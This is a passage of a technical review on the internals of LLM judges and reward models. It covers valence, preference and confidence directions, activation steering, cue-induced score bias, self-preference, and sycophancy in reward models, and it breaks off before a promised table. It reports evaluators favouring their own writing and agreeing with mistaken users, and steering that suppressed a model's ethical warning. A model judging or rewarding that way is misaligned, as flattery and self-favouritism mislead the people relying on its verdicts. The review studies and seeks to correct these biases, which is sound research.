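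The result about truth could come from preference alone, without a valence axis. Developers train assistants to be accurate, so a direction that recorded only what the model tends to choose would also separate true statements from false ones. When the researchers told Gemma it was a compulsive liar, the separation reversed, from 1.9 to −1.84. This fits a preference signal, since a model playing a liar would choose falsehoods.

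It fits a valence signal just as well. In the liar prompt, accuracy "disgusts" the persona, and the evil prompt describes "genuine pleasure" at suffering, so both prompts changed what the persona enjoys along with what it chooses. A better test would use a persona that chooses unpleasant tasks out of duty, such as a doctor who always volunteers to break bad news. If the vector scored those tasks highly, it would be tracking choice rather than pleasantness.

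Direct comparisons of valence with choice have a similar problem. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of decisions about pain and pleasure in one language model, built a direction from the difference between pain and pleasure. Positions along it correlated with the model's decision scores at 0.69 to 0.86. But pain and pleasure were perfectly separable from the first layer, where the model has processed little beyond the words themselves. The correlation also can't show that valence and choice share one signal.

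### Steering a model's choice between tasks

The preference vector strongly affects which task Gemma chooses. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations at the first task's tokens and subtracted it at the second's. As they went from strong negative to strong positive steering, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering by the same amount along a random direction had no effect.

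Steering just one of the tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, negative steering could stop the model from choosing a task, but positive steering made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, so positive steering can add little.

In one test, the prompt was a long business request that hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Gemma would normally point the problem out, but steering only the words that described it suppressed the warning. In a version with no ethical problem, negative steering of the equivalent words made Gemma invent one 49% of the time. Steering a neutral passage of similar length instead reduced this to 2%. The steering seems to have changed how Gemma assessed a specific piece of content,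 and a safety judge has to make that kind of assessment.

Williams considers this work the strongest evidence so far that a language model compares options on a shared scale of value and uses the result to choose. Two findings count against a simple version of that claim. Gilg and colleagues found that nulling the preference vector in Gemma changed only 1% to 2% of choices, while nulling random directions changed 4% to 25%. The model evidently has other ways to reach the same choice. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices even better, but steering produced a swing of only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the researchers tested only ten pairs of tasks.

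Another experiment shows that activations at the end of a pairwise prompt can mix preference with position. Copying the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order flipped about 84% of choices. It still flipped about 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so part of what the model stores there is something like "choose the second one", regardless of the task. Someone using a probe at the same point in a judge's prompt could mistake position bias for preference.

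### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a different signal in language models, one that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. This is similar to a state's value in reinforcement learning, which is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards.

The researchers built the axis from 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player has to work out the criterion from feedback of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, which let the researchers decide when the player discovers the criterion.

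In the first paragraph after the discovery, the player might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The paragraph meets the criterion at the dash. The researchers ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B, averaged its activations over the tokens after that point, and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. The mean of these differences is the value axis. For 25 criteria that the researchers had not used to build it, the axis separated tokens before that point from tokens after it with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

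That score probably overstates how well the axis performs. Tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph than tokens before it, so a direction that tracked position would also score well. Tests on unrelated material are more informative.

In one such test, Qwen answered 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" They filled in the reply themselves, and the reading along the value axis was higher for "yes" than for "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't just respond to affirmative words. Readings taken before any reply also differed between the problems on which Qwen usually said it was right and those on which it usually said it was wrong.

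The reading also fell sharply just before Qwen backtracked. The researchers detected backtracking from phrases such as "Wait" and "I made a mistake". Solutions with at least one such phrase had lower readings overall.

On 225 programming problems, correct code tended to have higher readings on the axis than corrupted versions of the same code. Shuffling the lines produced the largest difference, at 1.05 standard deviations. Replacing the variable names with single letters produced the second largest, at 0.69, even though the renamed code still works. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. The axis seems to respond to whether code looks orderly at least as much as to whether it is right.

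Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen towards high value, it backtracked less and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. They also showed Qwen its own half-finished solutions and asked whether they would reach the correct answer. Steering towards high value made Qwen answer "yes" more often, and less often when the question was inverted. The steering therefore changed Qwen's assessment of its own work, not just its tendency to agree.

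A third direction connects success with emotion. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to navigate a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Steering along the direction for punished moves caused backtracking, refusals and uncertainty, much as steering towards low value did. This direction also aligned with negative emotion concepts. But the overlap with valence is small. Williams reports a cosine of 0.12 between the welfare axis and the main direction of variation among emotion vectors.

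### How preference training changes the value axis

Jiang and colleagues next asked whether DPO changes what the value axis responds to. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

The value axis changed too, though nothing in the training refers to it. The researchers wrote each word on the list into the assistant's reply in turn and checked which one gave the highest reading. The preferred word came first in 21% of trials before DPO, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. That is still far below the 88% above. If the value axis simply recorded what the model prefers, the preferred word should have had the highest reading nearly every time.

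The effect also spread to unrelated work. When the researchers told 20 of these models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, just as they did when steered towards high value. Other words had little effect, and words that models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. Most LLM judges have had some preference training, so a judge might become surer of a verdict when its explanation happens to contain phrases that its training rewarded, though the study didn't test any judges.

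Reinforcement learning can also strengthen the link between valence and expected success. Li and colleagues extracted a direction for good and bad outcomes from Qwen3-4B as it moved through a maze. Before training, the direction accounted for about 3% of what the researchers could predict about future reward. After reinforcement learning on maze tasks, it accounted for 38%. The model also came to rely on the direction more. Removing it at three layers reduced the influence of good and bad forecasts on the model's moves by 2% before training and 19% afterwards. Valence and expected success might therefore be largely separate in one model and closely linked in another, depending on their training.

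### Separating desirability from confidence

A comparison within Qwen3-8B gives the clearest evidence that the two are separable. Jiang and colleagues used the same guessing game to build another direction, the boundary axis. It contrasts the paragraph in which the player first meets the criterion, before any positive feedback, with the next paragraph, after the player has received a +1. They then steered the tokens of one option in the user's message and measured how often the model picked it.

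| | Preference vector | Boundary axis | Value axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Built from | Choices between tasks | Paragraphs before and after positive feedback | Text before and after an attempt meets the criterion |
| Effect of steering an option's tokens | Probability of choosing it goes from 0.01 to 0.99 (with opposite steering on the other option) | Selection rate rises from 37.7% to 44.1% | No increase |

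Steering along the value axis in either direction made the model slightly less likely to pick the option. DPO also affected the two axes differently. It raised the preferred word's score on the boundary axis wherever the word appeared, but raised its score on the value axis only in the assistant's reply. In the user's message, the preferred word ranked first on the value axis in 19.3% of trials before DPO and 20.2% after.

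Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis encodes roughly how good something is, or how likely it is to win approval, while the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing. This makes sense of the results, because an option in a user's list becomes part of what the model is doing, and so something it can be confident about, only once the word is in the model's own reply.

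The evidence has several weaknesses. The boundary axis raised selection by an average of only six percentage points across ten words. The researchers read this axis at layer 19 but mainly used layer 21 for the value axis, and the choice of layer can matter a great deal. In Gemma, steering along the preference vector worked only between layers 17 and 26, even though the probe predicted choices best at layer 32.

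Comparing the value axis directly with the preference vector is even riskier. The models differ in size and family, and the preference vector failed to steer a larger Qwen model. Gilg and colleagues also fitted their vector to choices, which makes it more likely to affect choices than a direction fitted to something else. Their largest effect comes from steering two tasks in opposite directions, while Jiang and colleagues steered one word at a time.

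The experiments show that confidence can change without making an option more attractive. To show that the signals are fully separate, researchers would also need to change desirability and find that confidence stays the same. One result gives some reason to doubt that it would. Under strong positive steering along the preference vector, Gemma rated its willingness to do a task at 12 out of 10 and turned away work it described as beneath it, which looks a lot like a change in confidence.

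### What each signal would do to a judge

The difference matters because a judge would make different mistakes depending on which signal drives its verdicts. If valence drives them, the judge's errors should depend on how pleasant the content is. For example, it would overrate a reassuring diagnosis and underrate an accurate but grim one.

If preference drives a judge's errors, they should vary with the type of task and the judge's instructions. Gemma's least preferred tasks included requests for advice on bribing employees. A judge built on a similar model might give a low score to an accurate explanation of how a bribery scheme works, even if a fraud investigator had asked for it. A new system prompt could change this error. Pairwise judging would hide much of it because both answers involve the same task.

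If confidence drives the judge's preferences, the judge should favor answers that proceed smoothly. A solution with a slip, followed by "Wait, that's wrong" and a correction, could score lower than a fluent solution with the wrong result, and working code with ugly variable names could score lower than tidy code with a bug.

This last risk may be greater for reward models than for LLM judges. In Qwen, DPO changed the value axis readings on the assistant's own turns but not on user messages. A reward model usually reads the answer as an assistant turn, while an LLM judge usually reads the answers inside a user's message. In an LLM judge, the axis might instead affect the judge's explanation. High value would make the judge less likely to recheck its initial judgment, and low value could make it keep looking for errors, including ones that aren't there.

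Researchers could test the effects of valence, preference and confidence separately using one correct proof. They could vary valence by setting the problem at a funeral or a picnic, preference by telling the judge that it loves geometry or finds it tedious, and confidence by adding a mistake that the proof then corrects. The mathematics would be equally sound in every version. If only the corrected mistake lowered the score, removing a valence direction from the judge would not fix the bias.

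## What changes inside a judge when its score is biased?

The valence, preference and confidence directions all come from models that were choosing, answering or solving problems. To learn which signals matter in grading, researchers have to look inside a model while it grades, as Xu and colleagues did with LLM judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They found that misleading cues shift a judge's activations in directions that differ from cue to cue but partly overlap. Valence could be what those directions have in common, but the study didn't measure it, and no published study appears to have steered an evaluator along a valence direction taken from other material.

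Reading a judge's explanations is a poor substitute for examining its internals. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three judges with prompts that signalled what was at stake in the verdict. All three became more lenient, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. A reasoning model's written reasoning never revealed the effect in 4,560 judgments.

### Seven cues that shouldn't affect the score

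Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks covering subjects such as maths, medicine, common sense and social bias. One of six language models, chosen at random, answered each question. The researchers then altered each of the 4,500 answers in 14 ways, using a favourable and an unfavourable version of each of seven cues, while keeping the facts and logic the same. Seven judges, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

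The table gives the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Diversity | The author is an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | The author is a known extremist | −0.94 |
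| Authority | An academic-style citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Terser wording | −0.60 |
| Refinement | An expert has revised the answer carefully | +0.77 | No human has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 |
| Prestige | The answer comes from GPT-4 | +0.01 | The answer comes from GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Scornful, gloomy wording | −0.07 |

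Unfavourable cues had much larger effects than favourable ones in every judge. They lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24, excluding the two that lowered Llama's scores. The prompt reserved scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers, so most scores had plenty of room to rise, and the upper limit of the scale doesn't explain the difference.

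A judge that penalised negative valence without rewarding positive valence would produce this kind of asymmetry. But it should not lower its score when told that 92% of reviewers found an answer helpful, or penalise a note about reviewers twenty times as heavily as an answer full of contempt. The judge might represent the praise negatively because it classes it as suspicious, but the valence account is then untestable unless someone measures the judge's valence separately from its score.

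The penalty also varied with the subject of the question. The note about an extremist author lowered an answer's score by 0.55 points on school maths problems and by 2.03 points on a benchmark about social bias. "Citation needed" markers lowered scores the most on biomedical questions. A fixed penalty for unpleasant content would lower scores by about the same amount on every subject, so the judge seems to weigh each cue according to the question.

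### What the sentiment cue contained

The sentiment results don't show whether judges reward positive valence, because the favourable version of each answer wasn't cheerful. To produce it, Xu and colleagues had a language model add a few "objective, neutral, and scholarly terms". One original answer explained that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees must be in a forest. In the favourable version, moss and trees became "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". The gain of 0.17 points therefore shows that Llama slightly prefers academic wording.

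The unfavourable version is a better test of tone. It began with a question about how this could be any clearer, and it described wretched moss and a man in a miserable forest. Llama's scores hardly changed on any benchmark, and the largest average drop was 0.11 points. In the CALM experiment, by contrast, sad and angry tones overturned most verdicts. The format may explain some of the difference. A judge that scores answers one at a time in whole numbers could give both a calm answer and a scornful one a 6, yet still choose the calm one when comparing them side by side.

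Some of the other cues might not count as bias. If 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, that is a reason to doubt it. Xu and colleagues reply that people don't react this way. Annotators compared answers with and without the notes and rated their overall quality at 2.96 to 2.99, where 3 meant equal. But the annotators could tell that the answer itself was the same because they saw both versions, while the judge was given only one. The paper's prompt templates also have a slot for the answer but none for the question, though the paper defines a judge's input as containing both. If the judge wasn't given the question, it would be reasonable for it to rely on reviewers' opinions.

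### Turning score drops into directions

Xu and colleagues studied the activations of three open-weight judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B) at the last token before the score. For each unfavourable cue, they kept only the pairs of original and altered answers in which the cue had lowered the score by at least two points. They then subtracted the activation for the original answer from the activation for the altered one.

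They summarised these differences in six ways. Three methods estimated the typical shift, using the mean, a version of the median, and the first principal component. The other three estimated the boundary that best separates unaltered answers from altered ones whose activations lie unusually far from normal. Directions from methods of the same kind had cosine similarities of at least 0.91, compared with only 0.55 to 0.65 for directions from different kinds of method, so the direction found for a cue depends quite a lot on the method used.

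Each cue also shifted activations in more than one direction. The main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation between pairs, and five directions accounted for 83% to 89%. The shifts for the bandwagon and diversity cues became easier to tell apart in deeper layers, although both cues were unfavourable. This suggests that the judge was not gradually turning every unfavourable cue into one negative signal, which should have made the shifts harder to tell apart.

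Keeping only the strongly affected pairs excludes those with no biased score to explain, but it also makes the direction partly reflect the score itself. Just before a judge writes its score, its activations must contain information about that score, so a direction fitted to pairs in which the score fell will partly represent "write a lower number". The Valence-Assent Axis has a similar problem, because researchers read it just before the model answered.

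### Steering scores down and back up

To test whether the directions affect scores, Xu and colleagues added them to a judge's activations at one layer while it read unaltered answers, and subtracted them while it read answers that a cue had already damaged. They used the strongest steering at which at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the judge ranked answers about as consistently as it did when they edited the text.

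They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. If every score falls by one point, the distance is 1.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the bandwagon direction shifted scores by 3.43 points, while the actual note about reviewers shifted them by 1.66. Adding the direction for missing citations shifted scores by 1.62 points, compared with 0.78 for the actual markers. Random directions of the same size shifted scores between a sixth and an eleventh as much as the cue directions did.

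Subtracting the direction also partly worked. For the three cues tested this way, it removed 52% to 62% of the difference between the biased and original scores. When the researchers fitted the direction on some answers and tested it on others, it still removed 45% to 54%.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that biased scores may not normally arise through these directions. Steering had about twice the effect of the real cue, so a judge's activations may never move that far along the bandwagon direction when the judge just reads a bandwagon note.

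### Swapping one cue's direction for another's

The swap test is the most direct test of the single-signal hypothesis. The comparison with random directions showed that the effect depends on the steering direction, but it couldn't show whether each cue has its own direction, because even a general "low score" direction would easily outperform random ones. Xu and colleagues therefore took answers affected by one cue and steered Llama along the directions for three other cues, at the same layer and strength.

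| Cue | Matching direction | Other cues' directions (average) | Random directions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Refinement | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Another cue's direction had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the matching one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one.

All four cues suggest something bad about the answer, but they don't seem to lower the score only by moving the judge along one valence axis. If they did, their directions would all be estimates of that axis, and swapping them should make little difference. Swapping them removed more than half of the effect. The directions do seem to have something in common, because another cue's direction did better than a random one.

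We can estimate the size of the common part by subtracting the random effect from the other two. For bandwagon, this gives 1.38 − 0.31 = 1.07 points for the other cues' directions and 3.43 − 0.31 = 3.12 points for the matching one, so the common part is about a third of the total, as it is in the other three rows. This estimate is rough because the effects of two directions may not simply add. But it fits the one-input hypothesis better than the single-signal hypothesis, since the larger part of each effect is specific to the cue.

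The effect of a direction seems to depend on whether it suits the answers, and not only on how powerful the direction is. The bandwagon direction moved scores by 3.43 points at a strength of 75.75, and the diversity direction moved them by 2.65 points at a strength of 58.20. Both work out at about 0.045 points per unit of strength, compared with about 0.032 for the refinement direction. If these rates held regardless of the answers, the diversity and refinement directions would shift scores by about 3.5 and 2.4 points at a strength of 75.75. Even if the authority direction did nothing, the three would average about 2.0 points, well above the 1.38 that the researchers measured.

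That may be partly because the researchers ran each swap on answers that the matching cue had already affected strongly, which gives the matching direction an advantage. The authority row has another problem because its figure for the matching direction comes from a different method and a different layer than the rest of the test.

A more serious concern is that the swap test used layer 31, the model's last layer, where the judge's score is almost settled. A common valence signal in the middle layers could have split into several cue-specific patterns by then. The result therefore counts against a single valence axis at the end of the judge's processing, but ruling one out earlier would require repeating the test at layer 15.

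### What could the directions have in common?

The common part of the directions could represent valence, but there are simpler explanations. All four cues in the swap test add a note in square brackets to the end of the answer, while the original answers have no such note, so the directions could overlap because each partly represents the presence of a note. Llama lowered its scores even for two of the favourable notes, so having a note at all might lower scores. The common part could also represent the low score the judge is about to output.

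Bias might also change a general signal for how well something meets a standard. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of five open-weight models affect their ratings. The models rated how grammatical a sentence is, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how good a chatbot's answer is, and how positive a customer review is. In Gemma-3-12B, any two of these tasks shared about half or more of the components they relied on.

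Feldhus and colleagues call the components that a model uses for both ratings and yes-or-no verdicts the latent evaluator. The ratings collapsed when the researchers switched these components off. In four of the five models, this usually damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random components, so general damage alone doesn't explain the collapse.

Feldhus and colleagues also copied the activations of these components from a prompt that led to a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would normally answer "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed at least 99% of verdicts on three of the tasks. The effect was much weaker in other models. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations changed 97% of verdicts about similarity but no more than about 5% on any other task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to later components that convert the judgment into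 a particular word. The failures could also mean that the judgment signal itself depends on the format, though steering experiments at the same components gave some reason to prefer the first explanation.

The researchers report that one direction within these components tracks the rating, and that steering along it can raise a rating from 3 to 4. This direction would look like valence when the model rates how positive a review is, and like correctness when it rates grammar. Because the researchers derived it from judgment tasks, it may represent neither valence nor correctness, and its existence doesn't show that pleasant content activates it.

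### Predicting which scores will go wrong

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a judge's activations can be used to predict when a cue will lower its score by at least one point. They measured how far the activations lay along two of the bias directions at each layer, then trained a linear classifier on those measurements. They tested it on three benchmarks they had not used for fitting.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it had an 82% chance of telling a randomly chosen degraded score from a randomly chosen fair one. The text baseline, in which GPT-4o-mini read the altered answer and estimated whether a judge would mark it down, scored about 0.63. A more complex classifier did better on familiar benchmarks but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

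The comparison favors the activations because the researchers trained the linear classifier on examples of the cues, while GPT-4o-mini received no training and wasn't told which cues to look for. Several of the cues are fixed phrases, such as a note about a percentage of reviewers, and a text classifier trained on the same examples would probably have learned to spot them. The new benchmarks used the same seven cues, so they show that the warning signs carry over to new questions but don't test whether they carry over to new kinds of bias.

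Detecting a cue is also easier than predicting its effect. A similar classifier could tell altered answers from originals almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, so the judge's activations contain information about many cues that don't change its score.

A valence monitor would have the same problem. Nobody has tested whether readings along a valence direction predict a judge's mistakes. The gloomy rewriting, the cue most like a change in valence, hardly changed Llama's scores.

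### Steering a judge's preference for its own writing

Judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models, a bias called self-preference. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this bias by steering. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Because a judge's own summary is sometimes better, they used the majority vote of three other models to decide which of the judge's choices were justified.

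They built one set of directions by taking the difference between the average activations for biased and unbiased choices. They found another set by optimisation, adjusting a direction until it made the judge choose the summary that the other models preferred. The table gives the share of choices that each method reversed. A perfect method would reverse every choice in the first column and none in the others.

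| Method | Own summary, unjustified | Own summary, justified | GPT-3.5's summary, justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Difference of averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised direction, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The directions that reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary also reversed between 47% and 93% of its justified ones. Suppose the judge picks its own summary 100 times and is right 60 times. The first method in the table would correct 39 of the 40 mistakes but wrongly reverse 56 of the 60 correct choices, leaving the judge right only 43 times. The optimised direction with hidden authors would leave it right about 71 times.

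Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or is nonlinear. A simpler reading of the first two rows is that steering mostly makes the judge pick the other model's summary, whether or not that summary is better. DPO corrected only half as many mistakes as steering but did far less damage.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of proposals with similar blind scores. Authorship labels raised the judges' scores for overall quality, novelty and excitement but lowered their scores for feasibility. This is some evidence against describing self-preference as the judge feeling more positive about its own work, because labels that simply made the proposals seem better should have raised all four scores.

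### When a model knows more than its verdict shows

A judge's activations can also contain information about quality that is missing from evaluators' verdicts. *JudgeBreak* tested how often linear probes, reward models and LLM judges picked the better of two texts in 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety and text in ten languages. Probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B were right 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for both the best reward model and GPT-5.4 judging without special prompting.

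The difference was greatest for creative writing that experts had rated. Probes reached 96% accuracy, while reward models reached 11% to 15%. Random guessing would give 50%. At least 85% of the time, the reward models preferred the writing that experts considered worse.

The comparison favours the probes, because they learn from labelled examples of the kind of text they will grade, while the reward models had to apply what they had learned from other data. Even so, the probes were the best method in only 43 of the 95 settings. Where human annotators disagreed with one another, every method did little better than chance.

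The reversal on creative writing might come from a bias toward pleasant content. Good fiction is often bleak, and a reward model trained on chatbot conversations could score it lower for that. A bias toward tidy, explicit prose would have the same effect, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two. Researchers could check by comparing the model's scores for bleak and cheerful stories that experts had rated equally.

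### The direct test of valence

To test whether valence affects an evaluator's scores, researchers could extract a valence direction from material unrelated to grading, steer the evaluator along it, and check whether its scores for the same answers change. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with an LLM judge or a reward model.

Some researchers have steered models along emotional directions, but in tasks other than grading. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, describes a way of steering agents along directions for particular emotions. Others have steered evaluators, but along directions that came from grading or preference data. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses steering to turn a general model into a reward model from a handful of examples, but doesn't test valence.

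| Study | What the model did | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Kaiser | Chose between zones | Pleasant and unpleasant passages |
| Venkatesh | Replied to messages | Good, bad and neutral news |
| *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* | Made decisions as an agent | Texts labelled by emotion |
| Xu and colleagues | Scored answers | Answers that lost points because of a cue |
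| Feldhus and colleagues | Rated and classified texts | Pairs of texts deserving high and low ratings |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Chose between summaries | Biased and unbiased choices |

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Berg and Kaiser used a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and so did Xu and colleagues, so researchers could extract a valence direction from the emotional passages and use it in the swap test. Berg and Kaiser steered at layer 16, and the bandwagon direction moved scores by 1.74 points at layer 15. A comparison at those layers would also avoid the problem of testing only at the last layer.

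The three hypotheses make different predictions. If one valence signal drives most verdicts, the valence direction should affect scores about as much as a cue's own direction does. If valence is one input among several, its direction might affect scores about as much as another cue's direction does. If valence has no effect of its own, its direction should affect scores no more than a direction for something irrelevant, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes.

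Researchers would also need to check that steering had changed the judge's evaluation and not its reading of the answer. A judge that misremembers step four of a proof might give it a low score for reasons unrelated to valence. Berg and Kaiser ran a similar check by asking steered models to repeat an earlier passage word for word. Most models still recalled the passages well, which suggests that steering had changed their preferences without changing their memory of the text. But strong steering made Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B noticeably worse at recall.

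Asking the judge to rate how *bad* an answer is would also show whether the direction just makes low numbers more likely.

For reward models, a researcher could do part of the test without steering by calculating w·v, the reward head's sensitivity to valence, and comparing it with the head's sensitivity to length, agreement and confidence.

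## What inside a reward model produces sycophancy, and can it be removed?

A reward model can favour an answer because it agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that the reward models they tested sometimes scored agreeable answers above correct ones. Newer reward models still do. One likely cause is the training data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if annotators tend to prefer answers that accept a user's premise, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in itself.

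Fein and colleagues found a direction for agreement in the activations just before the reward head and removed it, but most of the sycophancy remained. The same method worked well for biases involving length and hedged wording. The answers in their sycophancy test had no warm or flattering language, which makes it harder to explain sycophancy as a preference for pleasant text.

### How often reward models side with a mistaken user

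Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, reasoning, school maths and academic subjects. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model favoured that answer.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
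|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The filter matters because favoring the user's answer can be sensible when a reward model would otherwise get the question wrong. Every model could get these questions right on its own, so the first column should be zero and the second 100%. Even Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, favored the user's wrong answer on nearly a third of the questions.

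Any shortfall in the second column means that a correct hint turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. This happened on 40% of questions for the older, weaker DeBERTa model. Its 63.3% may therefore be due in large part to general instability, because almost any change to the prompt might change its verdict. The AllenAI model is the clearest case of sycophancy, since wrong hints misled it more than half the time and correct hints almost never did.

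The rates also varied by subject. The AllenAI model favoured the mistaken user's answer on 76% of the maths problems but only 27% of the questions in PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set. A constant bonus for agreement could produce this pattern if the reward gap between right and wrong answers is smaller in maths, because the bonus would exceed a smaller gap more often.

### Nulling a direction just before the reward head

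To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues took the difference of averages between answers with and without the relevant feature, which gave a direction p of length 1. They then nulled it in each final activation h, with an adjustable strength α:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

They used full nulling (α = 1) in all but one experiment. To null several directions at once, they first made them perpendicular to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

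Because the reward head, with its weights w, comes immediately afterwards, the new reward follows exactly:

r_null = r − α(w·p)(p·h)

Here p·h is how much of the feature the answer has, and w·p is how much weight the reward head gives it. Suppose p tracks length, w·p is 0.5, and p·h is 2.0 for a long answer and 0.4 for a short one. Full nulling lowers the long answer's reward by 1.0 and the short one's by 0.2. If w·p were −0.5, nulling would raise the rewards by the same amounts, so the same operation can correct a bias for or against long answers.

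The reward models included both kinds. In the length test, each model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The correct solution was either concise, at about 170 words, or padded to about 480. The incorrect one had about 180 words.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution: before → after | Padded correct solution: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
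| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did well when the correct solution was long only because it chose the longer text, and nulling reduced its accuracy to about chance. The newer models favoured shorter text. Their developers had trained them not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this training overcorrected. Nulling closed most of the gap for two of the three newer models in the table.

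Nulling also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After nulling, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. One drawback was that nulling also weakened the preference for plain correct answers, which are better than hedged ones. On academic questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it preferred the plain version 99.7% of the time before nulling and 65.4% afterwards. On questions it got wrong, this preference fell further, from 98.6% to 33.7%, so the model became better at rewarding uncertainty when it was appropriate.

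Nulling had mixed effects on position bias. The DeBERTa model's accuracy in maths depended heavily on whether the correct option was A, B, C or D, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Nulling reduced this to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

These corrections had little effect on overall grading. When the researchers nulled several directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, the AllenAI model lost about 2 points, and the researchers' statistical test ruled out only losses of 5 points or more.

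Rewards can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes. In one Skywork model, nulling the uncertainty direction cut the average reward gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2, although the model ranked the answers about as well as before. Anyone who trains a policy on the corrected rewards may need to rescale them.

Another experiment suggests why sycophancy might be harder to remove. The researchers appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how strongly a reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its getting the question right. Fully nulling the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. The Llama model's response to stated confidence was already partly justified, so nulling it removed useful information.

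### Why nulling failed for sycophancy

For sycophancy, the user's message included "I think the answer is" followed by a suggested answer. Fein and colleagues built the direction by contrasting replies that gave the suggested answer with replies that gave a different answer. The table shows simple averages over the four sets of questions, before and after nulling the direction.

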